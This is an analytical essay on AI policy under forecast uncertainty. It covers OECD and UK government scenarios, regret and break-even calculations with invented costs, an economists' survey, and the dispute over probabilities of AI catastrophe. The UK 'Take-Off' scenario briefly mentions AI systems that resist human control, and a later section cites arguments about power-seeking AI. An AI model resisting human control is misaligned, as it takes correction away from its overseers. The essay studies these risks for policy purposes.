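Only the third version matches what the OECD reported. The first paragraph widens the subject from the rate of progress to everything, although the interviewees were fairly definite that mathematics and programming would improve sooner than robotics. It also mentions certainty, which the OECD's sentence did not. The new claim is trivially true, since hardly anyone can predict AI with certainty, but it sounds more hopeless than the original. An official who stopped reading there might conclude that expert forecasts of AI are worthless.

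The rest of the article is more careful. Pathak summarises all four scenarios, gives the OECD's reasons for the uncertainty, and repeats its advice that policymakers should consider the full range. The distortion is confined to the most prominent lines, which people are most likely to read. One article can't show how common such distortion was.

The OECD's abstract mentions the four scenarios but not the experts' low confidence, so a reader who sees only the abstract might think the scenarios are more certain than the experts believed.

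Specialists also alter findings when they shorten them. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of research on AI forecasts, reports that a quarter of LEAP's experts gave an 81% chance of AI solving a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, and another quarter gave 30%. In the original, the top quarter gave 81% or more and the bottom quarter gave 30% or less, and most experts in those groups held more extreme views than the review reports. The review also leaves out the words "substantially assist", which makes the milestone sound harder than the one the experts were asked about. Finally, it presents the gap between the two figures as a sign of forecast uncertainty, although the gap measures only how much the experts disagreed.

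## How policy is made when forecasts are uncertain

Official bodies have mostly avoided giving probabilities for the rate of AI progress. Instead, they describe several possible futures and advise governments to consider all of them. But money spent preparing for one future may be of no use in another, so officials also need a way to choose which preparations to fund.

### Scenarios without probabilities

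Hobbs and colleagues concluded that the evidence was too weak to discount any of the OECD's four scenarios. They said they did not assign probabilities because AI progress is uncertain. That is a weak reason by itself, because probabilities exist to express uncertainty. A better reason would be that nine interviews can't support reliable probabilities.

*AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), from Britain's Government Office for Science, sets out five possible futures that officials in any department can test their plans against. The office, which advises ministers and officials on science, built its first set of scenarios in 2023 with more than 70 experts.

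1. It chose five factors that were both important and very uncertain: AI capability, access to AI, safety, adoption and geopolitics.
2. It described two extreme but plausible outcomes for each factor in 2030, which gave 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32 combinations.
3. It checked every outcome against every other and dropped combinations that didn't fit together, leaving 13.
4. Experts voted for the five they thought most varied and informative, and the office wrote a full description of each.

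The experts voted to make the set of scenarios varied, not to pick the most likely ones. Three of the five current scenarios involve AI that at least matches most people at most cognitive tasks, but this doesn't mean such AI has a 60% chance of arriving by 2030.

The office published the first set in April 2025 and replaced it in June 2026. It kept the framework but rewrote the scenarios, made job losses a sixth factor, and added "Augmented Growth" to balance risks with opportunities.

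| Scenario | AI in 2030 | Main effects |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks | Limited use, little economic gain, most harms contained |
| Open Frontier | Same as Slow Burn | Wider use, considerable job losses, widespread misuse of freely available models |
| Augmented Growth | Matches most people at most cognitive tasks | Economic boom, many new jobs, people still involved in most tasks |
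| Transformation Economy | Same as Augmented Growth | Rapid adoption, widespread job losses, profits go mostly abroad |
| Take-Off | Outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Strong growth, widespread job losses, AI systems that resist human control |

None of the five scenarios corresponds to the OECD's "progress stalls", because even the lowest capability score describes systems substantially better than those of 2026. The Government Office for Science lists continued improvement as a key finding across the scenarios, but it is an assumption built into the scale. The assumption may well be right, since AI has already passed the plateau that the OECD scenario set for software. A department that wants to know what happens if progress stops will still have to write its own scenario.

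The scenarios also leave out any new action by the UK government, so that departments can add a policy and see what changes. This makes them useful for testing policies but unsuitable as forecasts, because the government will presumably do something. The scenarios can overlap, and the real future may move from one to another. To give them probabilities that add up to 100%, a forecaster would have to estimate how likely each one is to be the closest match.

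The UK and OECD scenarios are not fully independent. Hamish Hobbs, who led the OECD paper, was one of the outside experts who reviewed or advised on the UK scenarios.

### How departments use the UK scenarios

The office recommends three exercises. In backcasting, officials describe the future they want in 2030 and work backwards to the steps needed to reach it. In stress testing, they test a proposed policy in all five scenarios to find where it fails and who loses, and look for actions that help in several scenarios. In the third exercise, they consider shocks, such as a policy failing when they expected it to work, a trend stopping when they expected it to continue, or something happening that they didn't expect. For example, safety checks agreed with AI companies might fail because nobody can test a general-purpose system on everything it could be used for.

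The Department of Health and Social Care has adapted the scenarios for its own planning. It assumed AI capability would be high and used only the Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off scenarios. It then compared their effects on patients, staff, care services and equity, and interviewed clinicians, regulators and others to check whether the results were credible.

The department's reason was that its main question is how the health system will use advanced AI, not whether such AI will exist. That is sensible for finding problems that advanced AI would cause, but Slow Burn would have tested for the opposite mistake, in which hospitals reorganise around systems that never become reliable enough.

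### The evidence dilemma

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) covers a similar range of futures because bottlenecks in data or energy could slow progress, and AI systems that speed up AI research could accelerate it dramatically (as quoted by the law firm Wiggin).

The Safety Report, which is mainly about risks, describes an "evidence dilemma". AI improves quickly, while evidence about its dangers appears slowly and is hard to assess. Governments that act too early may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm.

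The *International AI Safety Report 2026* sets out what is known and where the gaps are, but it does not propose specific policies. According to CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*, a summary on a digital policy site, the report concludes that countries will need several layers of safeguards. It also favours measures that make society more resilient, such as better detection tools and stronger institutions.

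Several layers of safeguards make sense when nobody knows which one will fail. If three independent safeguards each miss a tenth of attacks, only one attack in a thousand gets past all three. In practice the gain may be much smaller, because one new capability could defeat several safeguards at once. The case for resilience depends less on forecasts, because a hospital that can restore its computers quickly benefits whether or not an attacker used AI.

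### Testing a plan against every scenario

Many measures depend on how fast AI improves. Suppose a government can wait, prepare modestly or prepare heavily. The invented costs below, in billions of euros, include the preparation and any damage it doesn't prevent.

| Policy | Stalls | Slows | Continues | Accelerates | Highest cost | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 5 | 25 | 100 | 100 | 75 |
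| Prepare modestly | 10 | 8 | 15 | 50 | 50 | 25 |
| Prepare heavily | 30 | 25 | 20 | 25 | 30 | 30 |

Regret is the difference between what a policy costs in a scenario and what the best policy for that scenario would have cost. If progress accelerates, the best policy is heavy preparation, which costs 25, so a government that waited and paid 100 has a regret of 75.

No policy is best in every scenario, so a government needs a further rule, besides the test, to choose one. A government that wants a chance at the lowest possible cost would wait. One that wants to limit its highest possible cost would prepare heavily. One that wants to limit its largest regret, meaning how much worse its choice could turn out than the best policy for the scenario that occurs, would prepare modestly, because that gap would never exceed 25.

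None of these rules uses probabilities, which makes them attractive when experts can't agree on any. But the results can depend heavily on which scenarios are in the table. If the government leaves out "stalls", as the UK set does, the largest regret from heavy preparation falls from 30 to 20. The largest regret from modest preparation is still 25, so the rule now favours heavy preparation. If the government also leaves out "slows", as the health department left out the UK's two slower scenarios, the largest regret from heavy preparation falls to 5.

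Officials who compare policies using a table of scenarios, without assigning probabilities, still have to judge which scenarios are likely enough to include. Every scenario in the table then gets full weight and the rest get none, regardless of how likely they are.

### Weighting the scenarios

The alternative is to give each scenario a probability and compare average costs. Let *p* be the probability that progress accelerates, and suppose the other three scenarios are equally likely. The average costs are:

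- wait: 10(1 − *p*) + 100*p* = 10 + 90*p*
- prepare modestly: 11(1 − *p*) + 50*p* = 11 + 39*p*
- prepare heavily: 25(1 − *p*) + 25*p* = 25

If *p* is the chance of acceleration, waiting and modest preparation have the same expected cost when 10 + 90*p* = 11 + 39*p*, so *p* = 1/51, or about 2%. Modest and heavy preparation have the same expected cost when 11 + 39*p* = 25, so *p* = 14/39, or about 36%. Modest preparation has the lowest expected cost between those values, so two advisers who put the chance of acceleration at 5% and 30% should both recommend it.

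A government may therefore need only a rough range, though how rough depends on the costs and on the other scenarios.

| Change to the example | Modest preparation is cheapest when acceleration has a probability of |
|---|---|
| None | 2–36% |
| It costs 3 more in each of the other scenarios | 7–31% |
| It reduces the cost of acceleration to 80 instead of 50 | 5–20% |
| It reduces the cost of acceleration only to 98 | Never |
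| Acceleration costs ten times as much under every policy | 0.2–5% |
| If progress doesn't accelerate, the chances of stalls, slows and continues are 60%, 30% and 10% | 11–41% |
| If progress doesn't accelerate, those chances are 10%, 30% and 60% | 0–29% |

If modest preparation barely helps, the choice is between waiting and heavy preparation, and the better option depends on whether the chance of acceleration is above or below 17%. An adviser who put that chance at 14% and one who put it at 20% would recommend opposite policies, so the government would have good reason to pay for a more precise forecast.

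Officials who work out these break-even values before asking for forecasts know how much precision they need and can ask experts an easier question. An expert who refuses to say whether the chance is 10% or 15% may be willing to say that it is above 2%.

Officials may know as little about how much damage rapid AI progress would do, or how much of it preparation would prevent, as they do about the probability of rapid progress. They can treat all three in the same way, by trying several values and seeing whether their choice changes.

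### Acting when a threshold is crossed

A government can also postpone the decision and name in advance the measurement that will trigger it. In an "if-then" commitment, a developer or government agrees to take certain precautions if an AI system can do a certain dangerous thing. In a press release carried by AAP, one commenter welcomed the Safety Report's attention to such commitments but warned that risk management still had few numerical benchmarks.

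Developers already use thresholds. The Government Office for Science, citing Anthropic, reports that AI systems crossed critical thresholds for severe misuse in 2025.

A government that uses thresholds doesn't have to forecast when AI will reach a given ability, but it still has to forecast how fast AI will improve after a threshold is reached. Suppose a protection must be in place before the time horizon for software reaches 576 hours (24 days), and a law takes two years to pass. If the time horizon doubles every seven months, it grows nearly elevenfold in two years, so the government has to start when it is about 53 hours. At the fastest of METR's three rates, it grows about 300-fold, so the government has to start when it is about two hours.

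Neither threshold would work well today. METR can't yet reliably measure a time horizon of 53 hours, and the best systems had already passed a time horizon of two hours by the end of 2025. The government could choose another measure, pass the law now with a clause that takes effect later, or find a protection that takes weeks to introduce instead of years.

A threshold must also detect the ability in time. Suppose the government waits to start heavy preparation until a threshold is crossed, and a timely warning reduces the cost of acceleration from 100 to 40. If the probability of acceleration is 10%, modest preparation costs 14.9 on average. Waiting costs 19, minus 6 times the chance that the warning comes in time. Waiting therefore costs less only if that chance is above about 68%, and false alarms would raise that figure. CADE notes that tests before release do not always predict how systems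 behave in use, and that developers often keep key information to themselves. Both problems make late warnings more likely.

### Paying for better information

The Government Office for Science distinguishes risk from uncertainty and holds that more data cannot resolve uncertainty. That claim is too strong for some questions about AI. For example, companies could answer the question of how quickly algorithms are becoming more efficient by publishing their data.

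The example shows how much such information is worth. With a 10% chance of acceleration and 30% for each of the other scenarios, modest preparation has the lowest expected cost, 14.9. A government that knew which scenario would occur could choose the best policy for it, and its expected cost would be 0.3 × 0 + 0.3 × 5 + 0.3 × 15 + 0.1 × 25 = 8.5. It should therefore pay no more than 14.9 − 8.5 = 6.4 for even a perfect forecast.

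A real study would be worth less, and might be worth nothing. If it could move the probability of acceleration only to 5% or 15%, modest preparation would be cheapest either way, so the study would not affect this decision. Information is most useful to governments when it could move an estimate past a break-even value and arrives before they have to act.

### What economists expect from rapid progress

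To set economic policy, governments need to know both how fast AI will progress and how that progress would affect the economy. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked about the two separately in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. The Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago published the working paper in March 2026, but the opinions are the authors' own.

Between October 2025 and February 2026, the researchers contacted 4,866 experts. Only 147 completed the survey, which took about eight hours. This response rate of 3% is even lower than LEAP's. The researchers kept the answers of 69 economists, 27 people in the AI industry and 25 in AI policy. They also surveyed 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public. The economists who took part were younger, more often European and less often highly cited than those invited. Reweighting their answers by experience and continent changed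 the growth forecasts by a small to moderate amount and the labour forecasts by more.

Respondents considered scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030, similar to LEAP's. They gave the probability that a panel of experts would judge each scenario the best match for actual progress, whereas LEAP's answers are shares of a vote. They then forecast the economy in each scenario and gave an overall forecast that took all the possibilities into account.

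| Economists' forecasts for the United States | Slow | Moderate | Rapid | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability of the scenario | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% | – |
| Annual economic growth, 2025–2029 | 2.0% | 2.6% | 3.3% | 2.5% |
| Unemployment in 2030 | 5.0% | 5.0% | 6.0% | 5.0% |
| AI's share of electricity use in 2030 | 2.3% | 4.9% | 7.4% | 4.0% |
| Work hours assisted by generative AI in 2030 | 8.0% | 12.9% | 24.2% | 10.1% |

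All the economic figures are medians. The overall growth forecast is consistent with the forecasts for the three scenarios, which average almost exactly 2.5% when weighted by their probabilities. The overall forecast is higher than eight of the nine government and private forecasts that Karger and colleagues used for comparison, most of which are about 2%.

The forecast effects are larger by 2050. If progress is rapid, the median economist expects annual economic growth of 3.5% and expects 55% of adults to be working or looking for work, down from about 62% now. These would be large changes, but 3.5% is far below the 30% annual growth that some writers have discussed. The economists often pointed out that companies had taken decades to make full use of electricity and computers.

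The economists were also much less sure about the rapid scenario. The median economist's 10th-to-90th percentile range for growth to 2030 was 1.2% to 5.5% in that scenario, compared with 1.0% to 4.0% overall. In the pooled distribution for rapid progress, there is about a 14% chance that less than 45% of adults will be in the labour force in 2050. A government that planned only for the median of 55% would be unprepared for that outcome.

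### Whether economists disagree about AI or its effects

Advisers who forecast different growth rates may disagree about how capable AI will become, or about how a given level of capability would affect the economy. To separate the two, Karger and colleagues extend LEAP's rule for splitting variance and divide the variance in economists' growth forecasts to 2030 into four parts.

| Source of variance | Each economist's own uncertainty | Disagreement between economists |
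|---|---|---|
| Whether AI progress is rapid | 4.9% | 0.3% |
| Growth at a given level of AI progress | 78.7% | 16.1% |

Disagreement accounts for 16.4% of the variance, and nearly all of it is about economic effects. This contrasts with Cunningham's 2025 argument that people who disagree about AI's economic impact mainly disagree about the future of AI itself.

The calculation combines the slow and moderate scenarios because respondents gave full ranges only for rapid progress and overall. Disagreement about whether progress will be slow or moderate therefore counts as disagreement about effects. This probably doesn't change the result. The middle half of economists gave slow progress a probability between 17% and 60%, which suggests a standard deviation of about 32 percentage points. The two scenarios differ by 0.6 points of growth, so this disagreement would contribute a standard deviation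 of only about 0.2 points and account for less than 2% of the total variance.

A more important reason for caution is that these economists expect even rapid progress to have modest effects. The middle half of them gave rapid progress a probability between 6.7% and 20%. If it adds one percentage point to growth, raising its probability from 6.7% to 20% increases expected growth by about 0.13 points. If it adds 27 points, as people who expect explosive growth might say, the same change increases expected growth by 3.6 points, so disagreement about capabilities would matter a great deal among them.

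Karger and colleagues acknowledge that respondents may have imagined different things in the same scenario. One may have assumed that AI progress would barely qualify as rapid, while another assumed it would go far beyond that. Some of the respondents' apparent disagreement about economics would then be disagreement about how much AI would progress.

In the invented cost example, the economists' disagreement over rapid progress would not affect the choice of policy, because their whole range, from 6.7% to 20%, lies between 2% and 36%, where modest preparation is best. If acceleration cost ten times as much, the whole range would favour heavy preparation. The disagreement would affect the choice if modest preparation were nearly useless, because the break-even value would then be 17%, which is inside the range.

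Agreement on forecasts would not guarantee agreement on policy. Economists and the public seem to differ more about policy than about the effects of AI. Their forecasts for growth and employment differed only modestly, but 57.1% of the public supported a federal job guarantee, compared with 13.7% of economists. Economists strongly preferred retraining, which 71.8% of them supported.

### The dispute over probabilities of catastrophe

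Forecasts of growth can draw on decades of data, but no similar data exists for the chance that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable disaster, and estimates vary widely. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts the researcher Yann LeCun, who believes the chance is effectively zero, with Roman Yampolskiy, who puts it at 99%.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments shouldn't rely on any of these figures. They say a forecaster has only three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic.

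- Past cases. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car accident from records of similar drivers, but no past event resembles extinction caused by AI.
- A reliable theory. Astronomers can work out the frequency of large asteroid impacts from that of small ones, but nobody has a comparable model of AI.
- Personal judgement. This leaves only the forecaster's intuition, and intuitions differ enormously. In the 2022 tournament, the median estimate of AI extinction risk by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters.

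A forecaster's good track record is weak evidence that her estimates of rare events are accurate, because ordinary scoring barely penalizes exaggerating them. If the true chance of an event is one in a million and she says 1%, her expected Brier penalty rises by only about 0.0001. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know every true probability, except that one never goes below 1%. They calculate that identifying the better one would take about a hundred million forecasts with logarithmic scoring and about a trillion with Brier scoring.

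They also make the political argument that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons they could accept, and that a forecaster's feeling that the chance of harm is 10% is not such a reason. Their example is a ban on releasing open AI models, which would burden companies and researchers to prevent a speculative risk. They think whoever wants the restriction should have to justify it.

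Despite their objection, they accept forecasts of AI milestones and economic effects, where forecasters can build a track record, if the questions are clear. They want governments to adopt policies that suit a range of risk estimates and are worthwhile even if the risk is negligible.

The main reply is that governments rely on probabilities even when they refuse to state them. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that officials have to work with rough and contested probabilities whenever they must choose and doing nothing is one of the options. In the cost example, if the other three scenarios are equally likely, a government that waits is acting as if the chance of acceleration were below 2%, even if no one has said so. A government that accepts only policies worthwhile in the mildest scenario would also wait, since modest preparation costs 10 more than waiting if progress stalls.

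Stating the number has other benefits. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith puts the chance of catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 above 10%. He prefers numbers to phrases such as "significant risk" because they communicate his best guess and make it easier to disagree productively. In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024), Hickman, who works for the forecasting site Metaculus, also defends giving probabilities for rare and distant events. According to a forum summary of the piece, forecasts show who is consistently accurate about AI progress, and they complement scenario planning.

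These replies show that a decision implies a view about probability, but they do not show that experts' estimates of the probability of catastrophe are accurate. A record of forecasting AI progress does not establish skill at forecasting catastrophe either, and Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone can demonstrate that skill. Break-even values answer part of Narayanan and Kapoor's political objection, because a minister can explain that a measure is worthwhile if the chance of disaster is above a certain level. People can then dispute that level, the costs or the likely benefits without trusting a forecaster's intuition.

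How much the disagreement matters depends on how expensive the precaution is. Suppose a precaution would completely prevent a disaster that would cost 1,000 times as much. The precaution is worthwhile if the chance of the disaster is above 0.1%, and the medians for both AI experts and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament are above that. If the disaster would cost only 100 times as much as the precaution, the chance must be above 1%, so the AI experts' median supports the precaution but the superforecasters' does not. Narayanan and Kapoor's warning therefore applies more strongly to expensive restrictions than to cheap precautions.

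Very large losses cause a further problem, because if someone claims that a disaster would be infinitely bad, even a tiny probability of it would justify almost any sacrifice to prevent it. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance of eternal punishment makes it rational to believe in God. *Big Bang, Low Bar* replies that the claimed probabilities of an AI disaster are far from tiny, but this answers the comparison only for people who trust those probabilities.

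A reader commenting on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay raises a different difficulty. To choose a policy, a government needs to know how much the policy would reduce the risk, and an overall probability of catastrophe doesn't show that. Estimating the reduction requires a baseline without safety measures, but companies try to make their systems controllable as part of ordinary product development, so it is unclear what AI without any such effort would look like.

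### Low confidence as a reason to wait or to prepare

People use low confidence in forecasts to argue for opposite policies. *Red Teaming Existential Risk from AI*, a forum post, argues that governments should dismiss long-range forecasts made with low confidence and deal with the harms AI already causes. Others reason that if experts can't rule out rapid progress, governments should prepare for it now. One reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay argued that if the forecasts are so unreliable, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be sure that restrictions are unnecessary, and wanted policies that would also be worthwhile if the risk turned out to be high.

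Low confidence in a forecast does not by itself determine what an official should do. Suppose she thinks the chance of acceleration is either 1% or 41%, and considers the two equally likely. If she must decide now, her expected costs depend only on the average, 21%, and modest preparation has the lowest expected cost, 19.2. She should make the same choice as a colleague who is certain the chance is 21%.

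Her doubt matters if she can resolve it before acting. If she learned that the chance was 1%, she would wait, at an average cost of 10.9. If she learned that it was 41%, she would prepare heavily, at a cost of 25. These costs average about 18, so the information would save her 1.2. Waiting for the information makes sense only if the delay costs less than 1.2.

The case for waiting to act holds only if better information will arrive in time and the damage done in the meantime will be small or reversible. The case is stronger if early measures would be expensive or hard to undo, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns they might be.

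The case for early preparation depends on three assumptions. The chance of rapid progress must be high enough to justify the cost, and the fact that nobody can rule it out doesn't show that it is. The preparation has to work, which is far from certain when nobody knows what the AI systems of 2030 will be like. There must also be a reason to start now, such as that training specialist staff would probably take longer than any warning period.

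Acting early can be right for some measures and waiting can be right for others. A government might start training people to test AI systems straight away, because the training takes years, costs little and would be useful even if AI progress slowed. It might also hold off on a permanent ban on certain models until it had stronger evidence, but draft the law in the meantime so that parliament could pass it quickly.
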